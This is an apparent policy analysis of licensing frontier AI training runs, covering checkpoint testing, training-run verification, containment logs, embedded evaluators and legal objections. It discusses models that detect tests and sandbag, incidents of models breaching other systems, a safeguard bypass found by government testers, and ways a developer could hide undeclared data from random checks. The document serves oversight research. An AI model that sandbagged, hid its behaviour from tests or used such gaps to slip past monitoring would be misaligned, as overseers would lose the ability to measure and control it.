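Once training has started, testers can examine checkpoints instead of relying on forecasts from other models. Finding a dangerous ability in a checkpoint is strong evidence, because the ability already exists. Checkpoints can appear less capable than they really are, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence.

One reason is that developers usually schedule smaller changes to the weights toward the end of pre-training. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model stopped partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than a model trained on the same amount of data with a schedule designed to end there. Someone who stole the partly trained model could probably improve it with little extra compute by finishing the schedule early.

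Post-training can add much more to a model's abilities now that developers use reinforcement learning to teach skills. OpenAI's 2023 report that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training is therefore a poor guide to newer models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research showing that models trained with similar amounts of computation can differ greatly after post-training, so it estimates the upper limit of what they can do instead of the average. An upper limit is more useful for licensing because an official needs to know how capable the model could become by the end of the run.

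Tools and prompting also make a large difference to what a model can do. With simple software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in a programming test, according to Pimpale and colleagues, while the best public system using the same model solved 62%. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports a larger gap in security work, where AI found none of nine software flaws on its own but all nine within a specially designed system. That system took months to develop, so a quick test of a checkpoint would probably have missed the ability.

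Testers should therefore do some post-training on a copy of each checkpoint and give it the best available tools. *Hinted Scaling Laws* puts the cost of one attempt by a frontier model at the AI Security Institute's cyber-range test at roughly $3,000 to $5,000. Ten attempts would cost up to about $50,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier training run. Time is a bigger constraint, because training continues while the testers work.

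Monitoring a model's internals might give earlier warning than ordinary tests, because the internal machinery for an ability sometimes forms before the ability shows in the model's behaviour (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims to predict when an ability will appear within a particular run, with a known rate of false alarms. Such a forecast would be very useful for deciding when to test, but developers would first have to show that it works on dangerous abilities at frontier scale.

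### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Some models have written in their chain of thought that a task looked artificial. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual if the test measures its inclinations. If the test measures its abilities, the model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

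If a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, testers will record only a tenth of its true rate of misbehaviour. Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as in the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026.

Tests can miss behaviour for other reasons too, and ordinary use can reveal it. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour before giving staff wider access to it as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic had found it hard to test long tasks on connected systems in advance. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic described the final version as greatly improved.

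Testers can make their tests more realistic. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method that estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations like those it will have with real users, though it cannot measure very rare behaviour precisely. If testers know the correct answers to a task, they can also fine-tune a copy of the model on them, which makes it harder for the model to hide its ability.

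### When the evidence could justify a decision

An official could reasonably refuse a run if the applicant's previous model already had a dangerous ability and the plan for the new one lacked adequate protection. A larger model trained in a similar way will usually keep the ability or improve it, so the official wouldn't need to predict a sudden jump.

Forecasts could also support refusing a licence, if the official takes their errors into account. Suppose a licence limits success on a cyber test to 50%, and the developer forecasts 40% with a typical error of 10 percentage points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the model has about a one in six chance of exceeding the limit. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the planned safeguards and how much harm the ability could do. Instead of refusing, the official could approve a smaller run or require security suited to the upper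 end of the forecast.

No forecast can currently rule out that a larger model will have a dangerous ability that all smaller models lack. If officials refused every run for that reason, they would in effect ban larger models. The practical alternative is to approve the run with limits and halt it if a checkpoint shows the ability. A halt could also be justified earlier if the model improves much faster than the developer predicted on the separate steps of a dangerous task, because the forecast behind the licence would no longer be reliable.

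Most of the evidence from trials with people, months of work on better tools, and failures in real use will come after training ends. By then, officials can only restrict the finished model or require the developer to delete it. If the licence requires the developer to report this evidence, officials could still use it to justify refusing the developer's next run.

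## How a regulator could check what happened in a training run

A developer could get a licence for one training run and then carry out a different one. A regulator would therefore need to check that the developer had not hidden another large run, that it had used the data and methods it declared, and that its containment had held throughout the run. A developer could comply on two of these points and still break its licence on the third, for example by declaring every chip and every run but adding undeclared papers on pathogens to the training data.

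Most research on such checks concerns treaties, under which one government would inspect another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing. To check a declared run, inspectors confirm that the developer made the model as it claims, then test whether the model has the required properties. To find undeclared runs, they account for all the computing in known data centres and look for hidden data centres.

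*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many of its verification methods would also work for domestic rules. A national regulator would have an easier job than a treaty inspector, because it could demand documents, enter buildings and prosecute people who lied.

### Finding a run that nobody declared

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, objects that AI gives inspectors almost nothing to inspect. Nuclear weapons programmes need large plants and rare materials, which satellites and air samples can help to detect. A model is only a file, and training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented chips looks from the outside like running a weather forecast.

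Koonin's example is probably smaller than the runs a licence would cover. By the usual formula, a model of that size would need about 240 trillion tokens of data to reach 10^26 FLOP, twelve times as many as the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 32,000 H100 chips for three months, and a regulator can keep track of that many chips. But Koonin is right that someone who finds the chips can't tell from outside what they are computing.

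*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 language model, proposes getting evidence about a training run from the chips themselves. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds part of the weights in its memory. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would copy those weights to the owner's storage and calculate a hash, a short code that identifies them. Any change to the weights changes the hash, but nobody can work out the weights from the hash. The chip would keep the hash where its owner could not alter it.

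Inspectors would later use a register of chip owners to choose chips at random. They would check each chip's serial number to confirm that the owner has not secretly resold it, look for signs of tampering, and read the hashes. The owner would then have to produce the records of the training run behind each hash.

The inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. Shavit calculated how many chips they would have to check for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, if each chip saved a hash about every ten days. If an owner had 100,000 H100s, they would have to check about 60 chips a year to catch a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 770 for a run of 10^25, and 24,000 for a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23. Smaller runs are harder to find because they use fewer chips, so this method suits a high licensing threshold.

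Shavit also estimated that finding runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232 people, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and inspectors who could each check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the legal threshold. A hash from the first half of such a run does not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there legally. A regulator could compensate by setting its detection threshold at half the legal one. The regulator would have to use an even lower threshold and inspect chips continually to catch a run before it finished.

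The larger obstacle is that the system does not exist. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Shavit also found no simple way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt, and a developer might hide a run on those. Developers might spread training across many small sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to cover small data centres too.

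### Comparing the weights with the developer's records

A developer would have to produce a training transcript, which contains the training data in the order it was used, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. An inspector repeats the training between two consecutive checkpoints, starting from the earlier one, and compares the result with the later one. The inspector repeats only a sample of these segments, because repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original.

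The developer could also give the regulator a hash of its filtered data and its settings before the run starts. If the developer later swapped in a cleaner dataset, the hash would no longer match. An inspector could use this to check that the records match the plan an official approved.

The repeated training never matches the original exactly, because small variations in the hardware change the weights slightly. Inspectors therefore have to allow some error, which they can measure by dividing the distance between the repeated and reported weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 100 units and the repeat ended 2 units from the reported checkpoint, the error is 2%. Inspectors who allowed only 1% would wrongly accuse a developer whose honest run produced that error, but raising the limit to 10% might let undeclared data go unnoticed. A dishonest developer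 might also try to forge a transcript that leads to the same weights, and the known defences have not been proved to catch every forgery.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces checks that need less computation than repeating the training and can be used alongside it. The paper defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince an inspector of what data produced a model. In the paper's version, the model's random starting weights and the order of its data both depend on a hash of the data. Changing one character of one document would completely change the order, which makes it much harder to invent a false dataset later.

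Their second check relies on a model's short-term memory. A language model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it has never seen. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, an inspector can calculate:

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d

If M for a document jumps between two checkpoints, the model probably trained on that document between them. If the developer lists documents it did not use, M will not jump for them. The test could therefore show whether a developer included material it had promised to add, such as the documents about well-behaved AI in *Alignment Pretraining*.

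Testing 1% of the documents in every segment would take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any segments that the inspector repeats. Choi and colleagues tried the method on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on published models with up to 1 billion. The memory effect became stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but seemed weaker near the end of training.

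This test cannot find documents the developer secretly added, because the inspector does not know which documents to test. Repeating part of the training run sometimes can. When Choi and colleagues added 5% more data from a different source to one segment, the weights changed by an unusual amount, and repeating the segment confirmed that the records were false. But they conceded that a modest addition to a few segments would escape their checks.

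The procedure also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own data during training, so the developer cannot specify the data beforehand. This gap is serious because models now learn to use tools in this phase. A regulator could still inspect the practice problems and the scoring programs, but it could not use this method to prove that the developer had used only those.

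### What random checks would miss

If a share *q* of a run's segments contains undeclared data, and an inspector repeats *n* segments chosen at random, the chance of selecting at least one affected segment is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With 300 checks, that chance is 95% if 1% of the segments are affected, but only 3% if 0.01% are. Raising the 3% to 95% would take about 30,000 checks. In a run with only 10,000 segments, 0.01% is a single segment, and the inspector would have to repeat 9,500 segments to have a 95% chance of finding it.

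Even 300 checks take a lot of computation. The earlier example run occupied 100,000 H100s for 35 days. If it had 10,000 segments, repeating 300 of them would take 3% of the original computation, or about 105 days on a cluster of 1,000 H100s.

A small set of hazardous documents would be very hard to find this way. Suppose a developer adds a thousand papers of 10,000 tokens each, 10 million tokens in total, to a run of 20 trillion tokens divided into 10,000 segments of 2 billion. If the developer put all the papers into one segment, they would make up 0.5% of it, a tenth of the share that Choi and colleagues detected. A regulator checking 300 random segments would have a 3% chance of selecting that one. If the developer spread the papers evenly, each segment would contain only 1,000 tokens of undeclared text, and the ordinary variation between repeats would almost certainly hide the effect.

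Even if a developer included each of the papers 100 times so that the model would learn them thoroughly, evenly spread copies would make up only 0.005% of each segment. Random checks could therefore confirm that a developer had used roughly the data it declared, but not whether it had added the few documents that a weapons condition is meant to exclude.

Looking for particular documents is more promising. The regulator could assemble its own collection of hazardous papers, search the declared data for them, and calculate M for each paper at every checkpoint. A sudden jump in M for a paper missing from the transcript would suggest that the model had trained on it. This would take little computation because the collection is small, but researchers would have to find out whether M still jumps when a developer trains on paraphrased versions of the papers.

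### Proofs by mathematics, machines and people

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that someone performed a calculation correctly, without revealing the data behind it. If a developer could produce one for a whole training run, an inspector could check the run without seeing its data or weights and without relying on samples. In 2023 Choi and colleagues judged cryptographic methods of proving training "impractically slow", and Shavit also found that they could not yet handle leading models. A licence should not depend on such proofs until developers have demonstrated them on large runs.

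Baker and colleagues considered how different verification methods could reinforce one another. They drew on existing research and 18 interviews with experts to describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually provide separate evidence of compliance.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record traces of what each chip computes | Needs trustworthy hardware; some existing chips may need replacing |
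| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Check whether the declared work accounts for the computing that took place | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
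| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| Intelligence gathering | Find evidence without the developer's cooperation | More adversarial, and hard for others to confirm |

Some security features are already common in chips because they protect customers' data. But Baker and colleagues expected that determined developers could get around the hardware layers until engineers made substantial progress. The methods that rely on people could begin with little preparation.

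Whistleblowing is the cheapest check available today, but like random sampling, it is more likely to catch large violations than small ones. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, a violation known to 50 people has a 92% chance of being reported, while one known to three people has a 14% chance. Hiding an entire frontier run would take many engineers, but adding a folder of papers to the training data might take only two or three.

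Harack and colleagues concluded that in 2025 states could not verify rules about computing in data centres, but that they probably could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose checking devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides trusted. The five-year estimate rests on pessimistic assumptions, including hostile states with military secrets, so a national regulator dealing with a few cooperative companies might be able to verify compliance sooner. It would still have to install the equipment, so a licensing law passed in 2027 would have to operate for some time without it.

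Baker and colleagues warn that checks using these devices could also expose sensitive information and concentrate power, especially if the same hardware could shut chips down. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Checking that containment held

A training transcript would not reveal most breaches of containment. If an agent broke into another company's server and then went back to its task, an inspector who repeated the segment from the saved data could still get matching weights. Evidence of the breach has to come from records of network connections, agents' commands and alarms.

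A developer can make these records hard to alter by including in each entry a hash of the previous one and sending the latest hash to the regulator every day. Changing an old entry would then change every hash after it, so the log would no longer match the hashes the regulator has. But this method can't show events that were never logged, such as an agent using a connection that nobody records. A regulator could reduce that risk by attaching its own recorder to the cluster's outside connections and comparing the two sets of records.

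Random sampling works badly because a short breach can do great harm. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted three days. If inspectors read the full records for ten random days of a 180-day run, they would have about a 16% chance of seeing any day of a breach that long. Software would have to examine the records continuously, while people reviewed its warnings and a sample of the records it had not flagged.

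Without trustworthy records, a court may have to decide even how many breaches occurred. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Outside evaluators in the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators are the closest thing so far to resident inspectors, though the companies invite them and set their terms.

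Anthropic said outside evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as the first evaluator, with its AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work and already had a commercial partnership with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

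OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a research non-profit, will assess the company's own tests of behaviour after training. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers.

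METR's work is especially relevant to a licence because it covers the phase of training that proofs of training data cannot. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR can sample that run's checkpoints, the records of what the model did, and the monitoring of its misbehaviour. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed scope, but that scope is narrower than it proposed. A regulator would also need to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and none of the four assessments does this.

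Altman had promised "employee-like access". A critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that under the actual terms, none of the four groups can read the staff's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to speak to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

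OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A licensing law should include the same right to disclose gaps, but an inspector with legal powers should not need the company's confirmation to publish.

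Employees may also hesitate to talk to inspectors. Two of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Interviews would be more useful to an inspector if the law protected the people who answered.

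Government testers face limits on access too. In April 2026 AISI took six hours to find a method that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards for all kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A licence could forbid release until the regulator had tested the final version. The regulator could then compare hashes of the weights and the safeguard software to confirm that the company released the tested version.

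### Secrets on both sides

An inspector who repeats part of a training run needs the data, the code and the weights, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection. The developer first gives the inspector only hashes of its records. It later loads the real records into the cluster, where software confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the chosen segments and runs the agreed tests. The inspector learns whether the run passed but never sees the records.

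The cluster needs hardware similar to the developer's, or the repeated segments won't match the originals closely enough. It also has to be very secure, because it would hold a complete copy of a frontier model.

The regulator also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well on them, or to give harmless answers to only those questions. Shavit notes that an inspector gains an advantage if the developer has to hand over its transcript before learning how the inspector will check it, and that nuclear inspectors also keep some of their methods secret.

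Evaluators have begun to run tests that protect both parties' confidential information. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a biosecurity test that used secure computation, which calculates a joint result while keeping each party's data hidden. The secure calculation took just over a minute. In another project, Google DeepMind staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and expected this to matter most for cybersecurity and government tests. But scoring a set of answers is a far smaller job than repeating a training segment, so these advances help more with testing a model than with proving how a developer trained it.

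Classified tests of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge are the hardest case because both the questions and the model's answers may be secret. The developer would have to bring its weights to a government facility, or officials would have to bring their tests to a machine that holds the weights. Either way, one side has to trust the other's security.

Even if officials told a developer only whether each checkpoint passed or failed, the developer could submit many slightly different checkpoints and learn from the results roughly where the secret boundary lay. Officials would have to limit the number of attempts, which would also make it harder for the developer to correct a fault.

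### When each condition can be checked

The table shows when a regulator could first get useful evidence on each condition, using methods available in 2026. "Not yet" means no current method would give reliable evidence if the developer were determined to cheat.

| Licence condition | Earliest check | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are secure against theft | Before the run | Inspection and attempted break-ins | New flaws may appear later |
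| The developer can shut the run down | Before | Unannounced drill | A real emergency may differ |
| The data filter is accurate enough | Before | Tests on a sample of the real data | Data created during the run |
| The design sets aside removable weights for dangerous subjects | Before | Review of the code; deletion confirmed after the run | Knowledge left in the other weights |
| The run stays within its approved computation | During | Chip records, power use and checkpoints | Work on undeclared chips |
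| The developer uses broadly the declared pre-training data | During | Hashes, memory tests and repeated segments | Published tests cover only small models |
| The model stays contained | During | Network records and resident inspectors | Connections that nobody records |
| The model stays below a set level of dangerous ability | During | Tests at checkpoints | A pass is weaker evidence than a failure |
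| The model gives people little extra help with weapons | After | Trials with people | Slow, and often inconclusive |
| Removed knowledge resists adversarial fine-tuning | After | Attacks by independent testers | Someone may find a better attack |
| The released model is the one that passed | After | Matching hashes | Later changes to safeguards or tools |
| The developer has added no small set of hazardous documents | Not yet | Searches for known papers may help | Rewritten or unknown documents |
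| Reinforcement learning uses only the declared exercises | Not yet | Inspectors can review the exercises and records | No proof that the records are complete |
| Nobody is carrying out a hidden large run | Not yet | Whistleblowers, chip sales and intelligence | Old, exempt or scattered chips |

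## The argument for licensing training, premise by premise

The case for requiring a licence, even though a regulator could not check every condition in advance, can be set out in five premises:

1. A dangerous model can do serious harm before its release, because someone may steal or leak the weights or the model may escape.
2. Some protections work only if the developer builds them in during training.
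3. Competing developers will invest too little in these protections unless the law makes them.
4. A state can judge competently whether a training plan is good enough.
5. The harm avoided outweighs the cost in delay, lost research and concentrated power.

If a milder rule would work as well, these premises don't justify requiring permission to train. The obvious alternative is to combine permanent security rules with required approval before release, so the benefit of a training licence is whatever it would add to those two measures.

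### Harm before release

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, compare AI models with medicines, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve before sale. A drug that never reaches the market poses little risk, but an unreleased model is a file that a thief could use at once. They think this difference raises the question of whether a large training run should itself need approval.

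The incidents of 2026 show that models can do harm while their developers are still testing them. These incidents include the attack on Hugging Face, the breaches at Anthropic, and a case described in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), in which a Meta model hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access. But nobody has reported that weights left the developer's computers in any of these cases, so the evidence for self-replicating escape still comes from experiments.

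A permanent security rule could deal with much of the danger of theft and escape. It could require anyone holding a large model's weights to isolate and protect them to a set level, and to admit inspectors at any time. But an inspector might find poor security three months into a run, when the dangerous model already exists. Approving each data centre before its first large run would solve this problem without a licence for every run. Because more capable models need stronger security, the approval could limit the size of the runs a site may host. This danger is thus a better argument for licensing facilities than for licensing individual runs.

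### Protections that have to be built in

Data filtering and removable weights have to be planned before training, but requiring approval before release might still persuade developers to use them. Suppose a run costs $500 million and removable weights add 5%, or $25 million. If a regulator refuses to approve a model without them, the developer has to repeat the run. Including them from the start therefore saves money on average if the developer thinks the chance of refusal is above about 5%.

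Carpenter and Ezell describe a similar incentive in medicine. Drug companies earn more from their newest products than from older ones, so they want the regulator to think well of them when they next apply for approval. They also do more testing than they otherwise would, because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers.

The incentive disappears if the developer expects officials to give in once it has spent the money, as Justice Douglas feared with nuclear reactors. It also does not affect a developer that plans to use its model only internally. For these internal models, a training licence would add a check that release approval cannot.

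How much licensing training would add depends on the protections. These look more promising against biological weapons than against cyber weapons, but the published experiments used models far below frontier scale.

### Commercial pressure and voluntary restraint

A developer has a financial reason to spend too little on safety even without rivals, because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a $500 million precaution lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, and the accident would do $1 trillion of damage. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society on average. To a company worth $20 billion, it is worth at most $200 million, or 1% of everything the company could lose, so the company would save money by skipping it. The threat of lawsuits would not change this, since a bankrupt company can't pay for the rest of the damage.

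Competition increases the pressure, because a cautious company also risks losing customers and investors to a faster one. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their training before 3 September, which is evidence that developers can hold back despite that pressure. Sanders's office overstated its case when it announced the superintelligence bill that day and said that "none of these companies have taken meaningful steps" to act on their promises to pause, as MeriTalk reports.

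But both companies acted after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and each decided for itself when to resume. Although OpenAI's pause was partly a precaution, it is weak evidence that a company would pause for months while a rival caught up.

AI companies may have both sincere and self-interested reasons to ask for regulation. According to Brookings, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar appeal soon after Altman proposed a licensing agency in 2023. A company that wants to be careful but fears falling behind has good reason to want rules that bind everyone. It may also expect those rules to hurt smaller rivals more. Altman's later preference for regulation that "does not slow us down" suggests that his support depends on how burdensome the rules are.

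Some employees of AI companies want much stricter limits. The Los Angeles Times article quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. They know the commercial pressures from working inside these companies, though people who sign such statements are not a random sample of the staff.

The evidence that developers will do too little without binding rules is fairly strong, but it does not show that the rules must require permission before each training run.

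### Can a state judge an application?

The fourth premise is a prediction, because the United States has no agency that licenses training runs. Carpenter and Ezell identify several conditions that make drug approval workable. The regulator can define the product, knows which companies make it, and can see when they develop or test something new. It has established tests for familiar harms, such as liver damage, and enough patients to estimate how often those harms occur.

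Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Other people can modify a model after approval, developers disclose little about their testing, and there are no well-established early signs of a catastrophe. Testers also tend to look for dangers they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell point out that banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had the same weakness, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

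Supervision also takes a lot of people and persistence. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Drug companies promised 85 follow-up studies on medicines that the FDA approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 five years later. A developer that got its licence by promising safety work later in the run might be just as slow.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI. Federal drug regulation began in 1906 without the power to veto new medicines. It added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. An AI regulator could likewise start with reporting rules and learn from them, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning works badly if the worst harm comes early.

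Koonin would require transparency instead of approval. Developers would keep detailed records of their models' abilities, tests and incidents, and a government body could read them in confidence and demand corrections. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) also favours incident reports and outside audits, because they would let the government learn about risks without hiring many more staff. Both proposals are easier to carry out than licensing. But incidents are reported only after they happen, and an examiner who finds a serious problem needs the power to stop the run.

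Koonin models his proposal on bank examiners. He notes that banks listen to their examiners because they need a charter (a kind of licence), deposit insurance and access to the central bank. AI developers need nothing comparable from the government, and his proposal might work better if they did.

Rulemaking could also be too slow. Under the usual US procedure, as described in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the White House budget office can take 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90 days. Together these steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and answer the comments. At the rate AISI estimated in May 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would more than triple in that time.

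Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from these procedures. The exemption would let the regulator keep up with the technology but give outsiders less chance to object to a bad rule.

An agency could probably learn to judge security, shutdown drills and data filters within a few years, since inspectors in other industries do similar work. But neither an agency nor the developers can yet judge, before training, how dangerous a model will be. The premise is therefore plausible for only some of the licence's conditions.

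Even a competent agency would lose power as training became cheaper. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that licensing would gain "a few years" at most. Their example is Falcon, a leading open-weight model of 2023, which took two months to train on 384 chips, at an estimated cost of under $1 million. Training it used about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a 400th of the usual American threshold, so its developer would not have needed a licence.

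If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, then in about five and a half years an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take no more than Falcon did. If the factor is 6, this will happen in a little over three years. Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate is therefore reasonable, but a few years could be valuable if governments used them to improve vaccines, screen orders for synthetic DNA and repair vulnerable software.

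### Delay, entry and capture

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes the Sanders-Casar bill. It argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, and that many of the worst risks remain speculative (ITIF, 2026). It wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development.

ITIF was objecting to a ban. A licence that most applicants could get would sacrifice fewer of these benefits but still cause delay. If 100,000 chips stood idle at $2 an hour each during a 90-day review, the wait would cost $432 million. A developer could reduce that by applying while it built the data centre or by using the chips for other work. Officials would also need a firm deadline for their decision. Better forecasts would help to estimate the benefits and risks, but it would still be a question of values how much delay in finding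 new medicines to accept for a lower chance of mass death.

The effect on smaller companies depends on the threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million in chip rental at the same price, so a $5 million application would add less than 4%. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.4 million, and the application would cost more than three times as much. Lowering the threshold to keep up with more efficient methods would therefore make the licence a much greater barrier to new companies.

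Kapoor and Narayanan see the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. They expect licensed companies to gain even more influence over policy and to dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. They also warn that if thousands of apps depend on one model, a security flaw in it could affect them all. They would prefer a diverse group of universities, companies and non-profits to build and evaluate advanced models.

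These objections partly conflict with the critics' claim that nobody can enforce a licence. If competitors can easily evade the requirement, it won't protect large companies much. Both problems could still arise if honest newcomers gave up while dishonest ones trained in secret.

Concentration would also make the regulator's job easier. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few companies, because officials can watch them more closely. To get effective supervision without capture, a legislature could pay for small applicants' reviews and require the agency to publish its reasons for each decision. The agency would also need enough independent experts that officials did not have to rely on the largest developers for advice.

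Open-weight developers would have the most difficulty meeting the licence conditions. Officials would have to rely on protections inside the model, which attackers can often undo, so a strict licence could effectively ban open-weight models above the threshold. A ban would slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but it would also deprive researchers and small companies of models they can study and adapt. Officials could instead let a developer train the model and decide after tests whether it may be published, in which case release approval would be the main safeguard.

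### Free speech and prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government action that blocks speech before anyone can hear or read it. American courts are very suspicious of such restraints, so a developer who was refused a licence might sue under the First Amendment.

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects AI development. In the 1990s the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption software. A federal court agreed that the licence restrained his speech, because the software communicated ideas to other researchers. An appeals court distinguished this kind of readable code from code that only instructs a machine, and the Supreme Court never heard the case.

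Mark and Scher think a court would probably protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which nobody can read as an expression of ideas. They also expect courts to treat much of what people produce with a model as the users' own protected speech.

If the First Amendment does apply, they would expect a court to treat licensing as an administrative prior restraint. The government could impose one if it set clear standards, decided promptly, allowed appeals to a court and bore the burden of justifying a refusal. This last requirement fits poorly with a training licence, which is supposed to make the developer persuade the government. If officials had to prove that an untrained model would be dangerous, uncertain forecasts would favour the applicant.

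Courts might also apply different tests to different conditions. A rule about network security applies whatever the model learns, so a court might call it content-neutral and ask only whether it substantially serves an important public interest. A rule about which scientific papers a developer may train on singles out a subject, so the government might have to satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

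Governments can pass this test, though they rarely do. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods of resolving conflict. The government did not have to show that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a court would find AI help with biological weapons similar enough, but might consider loss of control too abstract.

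Their analysis mostly concerns restrictions on release. Unlike a release, a training run communicates nothing to the public, so a licence to train might be easier to defend, but this is only a prediction until a court considers such a licence.

### Licensing compared with secret research

Governments could also classify AI research, making it a crime to publish certain discoveries. Mark and Scher compare this with nuclear secrecy, likening algorithmic advances to nuclear science and chips to fissile material. Published discoveries let other developers reach the same ability with training runs below the licensing threshold, so classification would address a problem that a licence cannot.

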